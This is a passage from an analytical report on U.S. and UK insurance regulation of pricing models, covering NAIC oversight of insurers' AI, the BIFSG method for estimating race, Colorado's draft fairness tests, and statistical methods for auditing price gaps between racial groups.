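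State law determines which parts of a filing become public, and vendors' contracts may forbid insurers to publish details. Regulators can usually still see these details if they agree to keep them confidential, but policyholders and independent researchers cannot. The NAIC plans a registry of third-party models and data. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the registry is not designed as a licensing system and would not relieve insurers of their duty to check their vendors.

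Many departments also lack the staff to use the access they have. In 2020 the NAIC reported that many had no actuaries of their own or had little money to hire outside help. Its staff now review models for states that ask, at no charge, and share the reports in a database open only to regulators. The NAIC (2025) set out limits on this service in a draft manual:

- Staff would review models only from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors that operate in at least ten states, with some exceptions.
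- Each state could submit two new models a month.
- At least four places a month would go to states that must respond to a filing within a fixed period, often 30 days.

In that draft, the checklist of documents that states must collect before asking for help covered only generalized linear models (GLMs). Lists for other types of models were to come later.

NAIC staff do not recommend approving or rejecting a model, and they do not analyze whether its variables correlate with unlawful characteristics or have a disparate impact. Although the state should be the one to decide whether a filing is lawful, a small department may receive an expert report on every aspect of the model except proxy discrimination, and have nobody on staff who can investigate that question.

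### The 2026 pilot and the dispute over GLMs

Regulators have also tried examining how insurers manage their models, rather than reviewing one filing at a time. In March 2026 the NAIC began testing a set of questions about insurers' AI systems, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. It goes further than the model bulletin described earlier by giving examiners specific information to request. The 12 pilot states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin (NAIC, 2026).

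States chose the companies and could change the questions. Some states used the questions in examinations of an insurer's finances or its treatment of customers, according to the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2026), and others sent them as a general inquiry. The pilot was due to run through September, with two rounds of public comment on revised versions. In August the working group's chair, Wisconsin commissioner Nathan Houdek, said the goal was to adopt the final version at the NAIC's fall meeting, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026).

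InsuranceNewsNet reported that trade groups had heavily criticized the project before it began. One of their concerns was its scope. At a meeting in June, Lindsey Stephani of NAMIC asked whether the definition of AI would include predictive or rules-based models. Coral Manning, a Wisconsin regulator who reported on the pilot, replied that the group was still collecting comments. In July the working group heard from three actuarial organizations about generalized linear models and the governance of AI. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC has broadened the pilot to machine learning.

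That term does not clearly settle the matter, because the NAIC's white paper acknowledges that predictive modeling can overlap with machine learning. The question matters a good deal because most rating plans for cars and homes are based on GLMs. Insurers can argue that state reviewers already examine GLMs in rate filings, so a second set of questions would duplicate that work.

This argument is strongest for car and home insurance in states that review filings closely. It is weaker for life insurance, where states generally do not approve premiums in advance. Limiting a review to certain types of model makes little sense for proxy effects. A GLM and a set of boosted trees that both charged $440 and $640 in the two towns would have the same $100 proxy effect, but an examiner might ask about only one of them.

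At the August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators to judge a system's risk by its use more than by its label. Imsirovic also suggested asking what a company did when its monitoring found a problem, since a dashboard that never leads to change is weak evidence of control. A reviewer could likewise ask an insurer that tests for proxy effects what it did when those tests found a problem.

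### New state proposals

In November 2026 Missouri proposed two car insurance rules that would ban surcharges on drivers who were not at fault in an accident and require actuarial justification for all rates by 2028 (Romero 2026, *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul*). Missouri already treats some rate increases after not-at-fault accidents as unfair discrimination (Missouri Code of State Regulations, *Rate Increases*).

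The ban would apply even if drivers who are hit by others have more claims later. The actuarial requirement would apply the usual comparison of price with loss to every rate. That could expose surcharges that match no difference in cost, but not a proxy effect like the one in the two towns.

A rule that New York finalized in December requires private car insurers to get approval before any rate increase, according to Simpson (2026), in *New York Finalizes Rule Requiring Prior Approval of Auto Rate Increases*. This gives reviewers more leverage to demand answers, but also more filings to read before insurers can use the rates.

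Connecticut's proposal would require insurers to keep testing AI after they put it to use and to have a way to halt AI actions they had not authorized, as Rodriguez (2026) reported on December 4 in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. The state's existing bulletin gives guidelines for managing AI and lists the documents examiners may request (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024).

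Repeated testing could catch changes that a one-time filing misses, such as a town relativity that drifts as residents move. It could also catch a proxy effect, but only if insurers had to compare results across protected groups, as Colorado requires of life insurers. To do that, they would need to know or estimate each customer's group.

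## Estimating race when insurers do not collect it

Most car and home insurers have never systematically collected race or ethnicity, according to *Statistical Methods for Imputing Race and Ethnicity*, a 2024 Society of Actuaries report by Baeder, Baird and colleagues. They therefore could not compare prices by race even if a state asked them to. Health insurers hold some data, but it is often incomplete. Some states would have to change their laws before insurers could ask. An insurer barred from pricing on race also has little business reason to ask, and customers who answered might later suspect that their answer raised their premium.

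Yet every test of prices or rating variables needs a value for race, either to compare what people of different races pay for equal risks or to see whether a variable keeps its weight once race is in the model. Insurers and supervisors therefore estimate race. New York's 2024 circular letter does not expect insurers to collect more data and lets them infer protected characteristics by accepted statistical methods. Colorado's 2023 draft rule for life insurers prescribed one method, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG).

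### From a name and an address to a set of probabilities

BIFSG adds first names to an older method, BISG, which uses only surname and location. For a person with surname s, first name f and location g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group with that first name, and the third is the share of the group's national population that lives in that place.

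*A Summary of Research Sponsored by the Society of Actuaries* (Andrews 2024), a presentation to state regulators, works through the example of Jose Garcia, who lives in ZIP code 63144, near St. Louis. The first-name column in the table compares each group with white people, but this does not affect the result because the final division cancels any common factor.

| Group | Share of people named Garcia | Frequency of Jose (white = 1) | Residents of 63144 per million of the group | Product | Probability |
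|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 92.03% | 77.4 | 5 | 35,600 | 99.2% |
| White | 5.38% | 1 | 39 | 210 | 0.6% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.41% | 1.30 | 37 | 68 | 0.2% |
| Native American | 0.47% | 2.91 | 5 | 7 | under 0.1% |
| Multiracial | 0.26% | 0.98 | 25 | 6 | under 0.1% |
| Black | 0.45% | 0.48 | 7 | 2 | under 0.1% |

Andrews's own figure, from unrounded inputs, is 99.1%. The ZIP code lowers the probability that Garcia is Hispanic, because it holds a much larger share of the country's white population than of its Hispanic population. Without the first name, the probability would be just over 60%.

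Location matters more when a name gives little information about race. Online College Math Teacher's *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (2026), a blog post, estimates the race of someone named Mary Johnson in Essex County, New Jersey. Her surname alone gives a 34% probability that she is Black. Adding the county raises it to 74%, and adding her first name then lowers it to 72%.

Multiplying the three terms assumes that names and locations are unrelated within a group, which is not quite true. Relatives who share a surname often live near one another. BIFSG also puts Americans of Chinese and Vietnamese descent in one group, although they tend to have different surnames and live in different places.

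The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft rule, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would have used four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and White. It has no category for Native American or multiracial applicants and does not specify how to treat the probabilities that BIFSG assigns to those groups. Even six categories may be too few, as *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) reports the criticism that they hide smaller groups with distinct disadvantages.

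### How often the estimate is right

Researchers can check BIFSG's estimates against the race people report for themselves. Baeder and colleagues did this with health insurance records from one state, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) does it with 1.85 million North Carolina voters. In the table, each person is labeled with the group that has the highest probability.

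| Self-reported group | Health records: labeled correctly | Health records: labeled white | Voters: labeled correctly | Voters: labeled white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88% | 88% | 91% | 91% |
| Hispanic | 78% | 20% | 79% | 13% |
| Black | 58% | 41% | 65% | 32% |
| Asian (health records include Pacific Islanders) | 55% | 31% | 57% | 21% |

In the health records, BIFSG correctly labeled only 2% of Native Americans and labeled 68% of them white. It found almost no multiracial people.

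Overall accuracy hides these differences. BIFSG classified 81% of the voters correctly, but labeling everyone white would have been correct for 67%. Xin and colleagues give a higher accuracy for Black voters, 74%, because they report the share of people labeled Black who are Black. A supervisor looking for disparities also needs to know how many Black customers the method misses, and in this test it missed about a third of the Black voters.

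Those figures leave out people for whom BIFSG produced no estimate, who made up 54% of Black members and 25% of white members in the health records. The software took its first names from a list of mortgage applicants, which included the first names of 86% of Black members aged 65 or over but only 32% of Black children.

Newer name lists will help. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, released in April 2026, includes first names by race for the first time since 1990. It covers every name that occurs at least 100 times, which still excludes the surnames of about 10% of the population. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found that 16% to 18% of Asian voters in North Carolina and Florida had unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of white voters. If the first name is also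 unlisted, the estimate depends entirely on location. Dasanaike and Imai used a model that infers race for unlisted names from similar names, which improved the estimates most for Hispanic and Asian voters.

Errors also vary with income. Dasanaike and Imai report that BISG overstates the white share of wealthy neighborhoods. Andrews's slides use the presenter as an example. BIFSG gives Andrews a 78.5% probability of being white and, according to a caption, would never have classified Andrews as Black. These errors matter for insurance because income is related to permitted variables such as credit scores. If the method misses the better-off members of a group, the members it identifies will be poorer on average than the group as a whole.

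### Probabilities or the likeliest group

Suppose 100 drivers each have a 60% probability of being white and a 40% probability of being Black. Assigning each driver to their more likely group produces 100 white drivers and no Black drivers. Using the probabilities as weights gives 60 white and 40 Black drivers, which is correct if the probabilities are accurate. To estimate the average price that Black drivers pay, an analyst multiplies each driver's price by their probability of being Black, adds up the results and divides by the sum of those probabilities.

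Colorado's draft called for "dummy variables" for each group. These normally take only the values 0 and 1, which implies labeling each person as a member of one group. An analyst who does this must decide how to handle uncertain cases, for example by dropping anyone whose highest group probability is below 80%, and the measured gap can depend heavily on that cutoff.

Using probabilities avoids the cutoff, but the estimates can still be inaccurate. The weighted average is accurate only if race makes no further difference to the outcome among people with the same name and location. Baeder and colleagues describe a check on North Carolina voter records, in which Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. Weighting by BISG probabilities gave a gap of 30.5 points, while a correction called BIRDiE gave 49.2. BIRDiE assumes instead that surname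 makes no further difference to the outcome among people of the same race and location. That assumption is reasonable for car insurance prices, since insurers do not rate on surnames.

### When location sets both the estimate and the price

Insurers often use location to set prices, and it is also an input to the estimate of race. The insurer charges $440 in town A, where group 1 makes up 20% of drivers, and $640 in town B, where it makes up 70%. If names carry no information about group, an analyst must estimate it from town alone. The likeliest-group rule then labels everyone in town A group 0 and everyone in town B group 1. The measured price gap is $200, almost twice the true gap of $101.

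Probabilities give the correct price gap of $101, because price depends only on town. But they also give a $101 gap in average losses, when the true gap is $251. Every driver in town B has the same 70% probability, so the analyst cannot tell that group 1 drivers cost $200 more than their neighbors, and cannot calculate the proxy effect without that figure.

Any test that holds location constant depends on how well names distinguish racial and ethnic groups, because only names can distinguish between neighbors. The surname Garcia strongly suggests that a customer is Hispanic, but Johnson is a weak signal because 54% of Johnsons are white and 34% are Black. The estimate is therefore weakest for comparing Black and white customers, which is often the comparison a supervisor most wants to make.

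### What estimated race did to a measured price gap

Xin and colleagues tested how the problem affects premiums. They matched the North Carolina voters, all licensed drivers in 100 ZIP codes, to the average monthly premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender. Every quote was for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then measured how much more each group paid than white drivers, first using self-reported race and then using BIFSG labels.

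| Group | Self-reported race | Mislabeling alone | BIFSG labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

The middle column replaces each driver's premium with the average for the driver's true group, so that only the mixing of groups could change the result. About 74% of the people labeled Black were Black and 22% were white, so their average was $2.08 above the white average instead of $2.66. The people labeled white included enough Black and other drivers to raise their average by $0.37, which left a measured gap of $1.71. Such mixing pulls every group toward the white majority.

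With actual premiums, however, the estimated gap for Black drivers was 29% too large. It was still too large after adjusting for age and gender ($3.26, against $2.55 with self-reported race), and after also adjusting for neighborhood income, poverty and unemployment ($2.27 against $1.74). The bias can therefore go in either direction. The figures for Asian and Hispanic drivers were too low before any adjustment and close to correct after it.

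The overstatement arises because BIFSG's errors follow location. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond its proportionate share, BIFSG's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count. White people in mostly Black areas were more likely to be labeled Black, and they also paid those areas' premiums. As in the two towns, the labels divided people by location more sharply than race does. The 29% may not apply to a real insurer, because premiums in this data vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, while real insurers also use the driver's record and car.

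Xin and colleagues do not propose their own correction. They advise using such a test as a diagnostic tool, and they point to better estimates of race, third parties that hold the data, and methods that report a range of possible gaps. To improve the estimates, *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) adjusts the probabilities until their totals match voter lists and survey figures. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) adds information about the setting where the analyst is measuring the gap.

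The size of these errors matters most when money depends on the result. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in its case against Ally Bank, which had to pay $80 million in 2013 over the pricing of car loans. Republican staff of a House committee later called the bureau's method "junk science".

### Asking customers

Insurers could instead ask customers their race, but Baeder and colleagues list several objections. Insurers would have to change their procedures, probably passing the cost on to customers, and would still have no data on existing policies. Customers may refuse to answer, or answer falsely, if they think the answer affects their coverage. Refusal rates also vary by race, so the people who answer may not represent those who don't. In the health records Baeder and colleagues used, 45% of members had no usable answer.

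Mortgage lending is a partial precedent for collecting race directly, because federal law requires lenders to collect applicants' race and ethnicity. Insurers would not need an answer from every customer. A sample of volunteers could show how inaccurate BIFSG is for an insurer's own customers, if the volunteers were representative.

Estimating race, like collecting it, also raises a privacy objection. BIFSG estimates the race of people even if they chose not to state it. Colorado's draft would have required an estimate for every applicant affected by the outside data. Supporters can answer that an insurer needs only group averages, but the insurer would still hold a file of named applicants and their estimated races.

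Government records are a better source of race data than vendors, which may have estimated the data themselves. For a 2007 study of credit scores in car insurance, the Federal Trade Commission obtained race data from the Social Security Administration. A state insurance department would need similar access, and an insurer could not expect to get it.

### Letting someone else hold the answers

A trusted third party could hold the data on race so that the insurer never sees it. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes a method in which the insurer sends its rating variables and claims to the third party, which adds the protected characteristic and fits a separate loss model for each group. The third party then averages the groups' predictions in the same proportions for everyone and returns the resulting prices, without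 revealing who belongs to which group.

Insurers may not want to hand over their variables and claims, so the design lets them transform the variables first. Transforming them more heavily can leave the third party with less information to predict losses. Customers may object to a central file of people's race, even if a trustworthy party holds it.

Deliberate noise reduces that second risk. Suppose a computer flips each driver's group with a probability of 20% before anyone stores it, so that no one can be sure of a driver's group from a single record. In town B, the 700 group 1 drivers cost $700 each and the 300 group 0 drivers cost $500. After the flips, 620 records show group 1, with an average cost of $681, and 380 show group 0, with an average of $574. The difference between the groups shrinks from $200 to $107.

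Because the third party knows the flip rate, it knows how the two groups' claims are mixed in each total and can solve for the original averages of $700 and $500. BIFSG's errors are harder to undo because they depend on where people live and what they earn, while these flips are unrelated to anything else about the driver.

The correction depends on using the right flip rate. If the third party assumed 10%, it would recover only $138 of the $200. Zhang and colleagues also develop a method for cases where the rate is unknown. Noise makes estimates for small groups less reliable. If 100 of an insurer's 10,000 customers belong to a group, a 20% flip rate would leave about 80 of them correctly recorded, along with about 1,980 people who do not belong. The correction is still right on average, but a few large claims among those 1,980 could obscure the group's real costs. Noise also doesn't help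 if customers refuse to answer, although a guarantee that no stored record shows a person's race with certainty might persuade some of them.

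## Testing whether equal risks pay equal prices

With estimates of customers' race, a supervisor can compare what each group pays. In the two towns the group price gap is $101, but the insurer could reply that most of group 1 lives where claims cost more. The supervisor can account for this by comparing customers who are alike in the ways that count as risk. The remaining price difference between the groups is the conditional price gap.

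Analysts usually measure it with a regression on the prices themselves:

price = a + b × group + c₁x₁ + … + cₖxₖ + residual

Here group equals 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else. The x's are the controls, the risk factors the analyst has chosen to hold constant, and b is the conditional price gap in dollars. The equation includes no claims data unless the analyst adds them as a control, so "equal risk" means only that two customers have the same values of the controls.

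### The choice of controls

For the two towns, the only possible control is town, and b is correct with or without it. If the analyst includes town, b is zero, because neighbors pay the same price whatever their group. If the analyst leaves it out, b is $101, or 19% of the average price of $540.

| What raises expected loss | Proxy effect | Gap with town held constant | Gap without that control |
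|---|---|---|---|
| Town only | $0 | $0 | about $50 |
| Group only | $100 | $0 | about $50 |
| Town and group | $100 | $0 | $101 |

The price gap between groups does not measure the proxy effect, whether or not the regression controls for town. With the control, no gap appears even if an insurer uses town purely as a stand-in for group, and without it, a gap appears even if the insurer's prices reflect only the towns' own risk. The analyst has to decide whether town is a legitimate risk factor before running the regression, so the regression cannot settle that question.

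Supervisors can control only for factors that nobody disputes and treat any remaining price gap as a reason to look further. Colorado's regulators took roughly this approach.

### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado released the draft rule in late September 2023 and allowed a month for comments, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The rule covered life insurers that used external consumer data, or models built on such data, in underwriting. Each insurer would have had to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG and run two regressions every year, comparing Hispanic, Black and Asian Pacific Islander applicants with white ones.

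Section 6 of the Colorado Division of Insurance draft prescribes a logistic regression for approvals, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of approval. The insurer may include five controls: policy type, face amount (the sum payable at death), age, gender and tobacco use. If no group's coefficient has a p-value below 0.05, testing ends. Otherwise the insurer converts the coefficient into percentage points, because the same coefficient has different effects at different approval rates. A coefficient of −0.54 lowers a 90% approval rate to 84%, but a 50% rate to 37%. If the difference is less than five points, testing ends. If it is larger, the insurer follows section 8 to look for the external variable responsible.

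Section 7 applies the same steps to price, using a linear regression and the same five optional controls. The outcome is the yearly premium per $1,000 of face amount, so a $500,000 policy that costs $600 a year has a rate of $1.20. Again, a p-value of 0.05 or more ends the test, and a statistically significant gap leads to section 8 only if it is at least 5%.

The draft is unclear about what the 5% refers to. One sentence compares the group's rate with the average for all policies, while the next refers to the difference in rates. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are Black, half are white, and the Black customers pay 8% more. Their rate is about 4% above the overall average, which would end the test, but the 8% difference between the two groups is above 5%.

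The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the aim but questioned the controls. It thought health history would be an appropriate addition, and it objected that the definition of policy type groups whole life insurance, which has guarantees, with universal life, which does not. Life insurers base much of their underwriting on health, so if diabetes is more common in one group, a test that leaves out health history will show a gap even for an insurer that assesses every applicant accurately. The case for leaving it out is that a control can hide a proxy effect, as controlling for town does, and a vendor's health score might do the same. A broad screen followed by a closer review is a reasonable answer, provided that the review can clear an insurer that has done nothing wrong.

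The screen also differs from the statute it was meant to implement. The test in Colorado's 2021 act is whether a group's worse outcome exceeds what the correlation with losses reasonably supports, but sections 6 and 7 use no claims data. Leaving them out is practical because a life insurer may wait decades to learn whether its prices were right. Still, an insurer could fail both sections even if its prices matched mortality exactly.

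The Academy pointed out that p-values shrink as samples grow, and that small insurers may have too few applicants in each group for a significant result. The 5% threshold keeps large insurers from failing over trivial gaps, but under the draft a small insurer could still pass with a large gap because its result isn't statistically significant.

### The draft's status

Colorado has not adopted the draft. In 2024 the life insurers' trade association, the ACLI, proposed an alternative that gave insurers more choice over how to estimate race. In its comments on that version, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) doubted that insurers needed to start with a regression, since Colorado might have too few life insurance applications. According to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), the division had published no update to its own draft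 by September 2025.

Meanwhile, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the state's companion rule on governance, which has applied to life insurers since November 2023, to private car insurers and health plans from October 15, 2025. For car insurers, the rule expressly covers telematics as external data. Insurers must keep an inventory of their models, have their board oversee them, and maintain controls to detect unfair discrimination by race. They must also describe their quantitative testing "pursuant to requirements established by the Division", but no such requirements exist.

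The division has dealt with this by waiving the description. A bulletin of October 2024 excused life insurers from it for that year's report, and a version reissued a year later extended the waiver to 2025 but expected a description after that. The division reissued the bulletin again on June 10, 2026, and according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers and lasts until the state adopts testing rules. Five years after the act, Colorado insurers have to document how they would look for unfair discrimination but do not have to report a price comparison by race.

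### The Illinois study

Journalists, not the regulators, have run this test. In 2017 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and Consumer Reports compared car insurance prices with claims in four states. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* explains that the reporters bought quotes for every ZIP code using the same customer profile, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a clean record who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. Any difference between quotes from one insurer therefore had to come from location.

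To measure risk, they asked all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for claims data by ZIP code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied it. They calculated the average loss in each ZIP code by dividing the dollars that all insurers paid on liability claims there by the number of insured cars. For each insurer, they then fitted one curve of premium against average loss for ZIP codes with mostly minority residents and another for the rest, and compared the two.

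The largest gaps were in Illinois, where 33 of 34 insurers charged at least 10% more in minority ZIP codes than in white ones with similar losses, and the other charged 9% more. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compares two Chicago neighborhoods. Insurers paid out $172 a year per car in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority area, and $216 in Lake View, which is largely white. But Geico Casualty quoted the same driver $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

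Controlling for average loss favors insurers because average loss, like the payouts in the Missouri regulator's report, already includes any proxy effect. A price gap that remains after this control suggests that prices depart from losses, which is also a problem under traditional rate law.

The industry disputed that any real gap remained. In *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, Lynch (2017), chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, objected mainly that the study compared one driver's premium with the average losses of everyone in the ZIP code. Suppose that people who drive a lot cost $200 to insure and people who drive little cost $100, wherever they live. In one ZIP code everyone drives a lot, and in a second, mostly minority one everyone drives little. An insurer that charges a high-mileage driver $200 in both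 places is pricing correctly, yet the ratio of that premium to average loss is 1.0 in the first ZIP code and 2.0 in the second.

The objection is sound in principle, but the bias could run in either direction. The objection would explain the Illinois results only if residents of minority ZIP codes were cheaper to insure, apart from where they live, than residents of white ZIP codes with the same average loss. Lower mileage would have that effect, as would smaller policies, because Illinois supplied raw payouts and drivers with less coverage generate smaller ones. If residents of minority ZIP codes instead had worse driving records or credit, the study would have understated the gap.

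Lynch also argued that one insurer's losses can differ from the statewide figures. The reporters could check this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in a California filing. With those figures, the gap at its subsidiary Allied rose from 14% to 21%. In Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), the two publications replied that insurers do not release their losses by ZIP code and offered to analyze the data if insurers released it.

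The Illinois and California insurance departments both criticized the study's method. But California later made Nationwide and USAA adjust their rates, according to Consumer Watchdog's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates*. The state's review traced the disparities to insurers' misuse of a provision that lets them group neighboring ZIP codes into one territory.

Most of the Illinois gaps nearly vanished when the reporters looked at Chicago alone. Allstate Indemnity's ratio of minority to white prices fell from 1.42 statewide to 1.02 in the city, and only eight of the 34 insurers stayed above 1.10. This is partly because a 1972 law makes each insurer charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago. The statewide gap therefore depends heavily on comparisons that involve places outside the city.

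### Why ordinary standard errors fail on prices

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, reanalyzed the Illinois quotes, which cover 923 ZIP codes, 104 of them mostly minority. For each insurer they fitted

ln(price) = a + b × minority + c × ln(average loss) + d × Chicago + residual

where minority and Chicago are yes-or-no indicators. Raising e to the power b gives the ratio of prices in minority ZIP codes to those in comparable white ones. The ratios ran from 1.09 to 1.43. At the average premium of $370, that is a gap of $34 to $158 a year.

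Since prices inside Chicago vary so little, most of this gap probably comes from minority ZIP codes elsewhere in Illinois. Some of these may be suburbs where traffic and repair costs are closer to Chicago's than to those of the rural areas in the comparison. Huang and Hooker accept that approved factors they could not observe, including territory, may explain part of the gap. They present the results as an illustration of their method and draw no conclusion about any insurer's intent.

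Their main point is that the usual formula for the standard error, which every p-value depends on, wrongly treats price residuals as random draws. That assumption suits claims, because two identical drivers can have different luck. But an insurer sets prices with a fixed formula, so the same profile submitted twice gets the same quote. The residuals arise where the auditor's short equation fails to match the insurer's longer one, and these mismatches can be larger in some kinds of ZIP code than in others.

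Suppose a state has 800 white ZIP codes and 100 minority ones, and that prices typically differ from the auditor's equation by $20 in the white ones and $60 in the minority ones. The ordinary formula pools all 900 residuals and gives a standard error of about $2.90 for the gap between the two groups. Estimating the spread of residuals separately for each group gives the correct figure, about $6.00. If the typical residuals were instead $60 in the white ZIP codes and $20 in the minority ones, the ordinary formula would give about $6.00 and the correct figure would be about $2.90. Because the ordinary formula can make the standard error too small or too large, an auditor cannot correct for it just by being cautious.

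Huang and Hooker recommend a "sandwich" estimator, which lets the size of the residuals vary with the controls and the group. In Illinois, it multiplied the standard errors by 0.69 to 1.78, but all 34 price gaps were significant under both formulas.

The corrected formula still assumes that the auditor drew the profiles at random, which fits a sample of test quotes better than a state's ZIP codes. If an auditor has every price that an insurer charges, the gap among those customers is known exactly, and a standard error describes only how much the gap might vary with different customers.

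### Testing against a tolerance

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap unless the data show one, so an insurer with few customers tends to pass. Huang and Hooker instead use equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation for showing that two versions of a medicine work alike. The auditor sets a tolerance in advance and presumes that the gap exceeds it. The insurer passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside. If the interval crosses the limit, the auditor needs more data.

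The following table uses a tolerance of $27, which is 5% of the $540 average price in the two towns, and compares the result with the result under Colorado's draft.

| Measured gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Colorado's draft | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $4 | $8 to $22 | Significant but under 5%, so testing ends | Pass |
| $35 | $20 | $2 to $68 | Not significant, so testing ends | Insufficient information |
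| $60 | $10 | $44 to $76 | Go to section 8 | Fail |

The two methods differ on the middle row, where the measured gap exceeds 5% but the data are limited. Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the insurer, which controls the model and holds the data. That burden can be heavy. Suppose prices vary by about $100 around the auditor's equation and the protected group makes up 5% of customers. The insurer would need around 780 policies for the interval to stay within $27 of zero, even if the measured gap were zero.

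In Illinois, Huang and Hooker tested each insurer against two tolerances. The dollar gap had to stay within 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, a margin they took from Colorado's draft. The price ratio also had to stay between 0.80 and 1.25. The 0.80 comes from employment discrimination law and does not appear in the draft.

All 34 insurers failed at the 5% margin. The 17 with the smallest gaps, from $34 to $74, would pass if a supervisor tolerated a 25% difference, because their whole intervals lie inside the ratio band. Another eight have intervals that cross the band's upper limit, and nine have intervals wholly above it. Colorado wrote its 5% margin for life insurance, and Huang and Hooker acknowledge that neither figure is based on what the gaps cost consumers.

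### The "ethnicity penalty" in the United Kingdom

In 2022 the British charity Citizens Advice analyzed 18,000 car insurance costs reported by people who had sought its help with debt. People of color paid £250 a year more than white people on average. According to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, this held regardless of gender, age and income. But people in debt may not represent all drivers, and the listed controls leave out where people lived and what they drove. Even one missing control can make a large difference to the result.

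The charity also collected 649 quotes for six invented customers in eight English postcodes, keeping the car, job, claims history and most other details the same. Quotes were at least £280 higher in the areas where many people of color live. *Ethnicity penalty adds £280 to car insurance costs* reports that changing the customer's name made no statistically significant difference. Everyone in the expensive postcodes faced the higher price, whatever their ethnicity.

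The National's *Ethnic minority drivers in UK pay more for car insurance* (2022) reports the insurers' association's answer that two people of different ethnicities pay the same premium if their postcode and other rating factors are the same. The quotes support both the association and the charity, because the gap is nil with postcode as a control and £280 without it, as with the $0 and $101 in the two towns. The study has no claims data, so it cannot show how much of the £280 reflects the cost of insuring cars in those areas. Eight postcodes are also too few to separate ethnic makeup from traffic, theft and other differences between places.

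Hann, Lynn and colleagues returned to the subject a year later in *Discriminatory Pricing*, and Citizens Advice said that people of color were still paying £250 more a year for car insurance. In *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year*, the charity called on the Financial Conduct Authority to monitor the price differences and act against firms that could not explain them. It also argued that the differences might amount to indirect discrimination under the Equality Act.

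### Comparing claims with premiums

A supervisor can avoid choosing controls by comparing loss ratios. A group's loss ratio is the claims the insurer pays for its members divided by the premiums they pay. If one group has a lower loss ratio than another, the insurer is charging it more relative to its cost. NAMIC's *Matching rate to risk* lists loss ratios among the outcomes that insurance economists examine for unfair discrimination. Lynch's objection to the Illinois study would not apply, because the claims and the premiums come from the same drivers.

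In the two towns, before expenses, group 1's loss ratio is $678 / $596 = 1.14 and group 0's is $427 / $495 = 0.86. By this measure group 0 pays too much, although group 1 pays higher prices. This happens because the ban on pricing by group spreads part of group 1's cost over everybody.

Loss ratios are noisier than prices because they depend on claims, which are erratic. If one driver's annual losses have a standard deviation of $3,400, as in the earlier rate filing example, the loss ratio for 900 drivers has a standard error of about 0.19, which is larger than the 0.14 by which group 1's ratio exceeds 1. Fixed expenses also lower the ratio on cheap policies, so a small difference between groups can arise without discrimination.

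Estimating race distorts the loss ratios more than it distorts the price gap. If the analyst has only town-based probabilities of race, the price gap is still correct, but both loss ratios come out at exactly 1.00 instead of 1.14 and 0.86.

### Why the criteria conflict

Equal average prices and equal loss ratios are both plausible meanings of fairness, but an insurer cannot deliver both when the groups differ in average cost. If two groups pay the same on average, the one that costs more must have the higher loss ratio. Huang and Hooker cite more general results showing that several common fairness criteria cannot hold together unless the groups have the same underlying rates.

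The next table shows four ways to price the two towns. Each collects the same total and charges everyone within a town the same price, so the conditional price gap with town held constant is always zero.

| Price in A and B | Difference between towns | Group price gap | Group 1 loss ratio | Group 0 loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $540, $540 | $0 | $0 | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| $490, $590 | $100 | about $50 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
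| $440, $640 | $200 | $101 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| $292, $788 | $496 | $251 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

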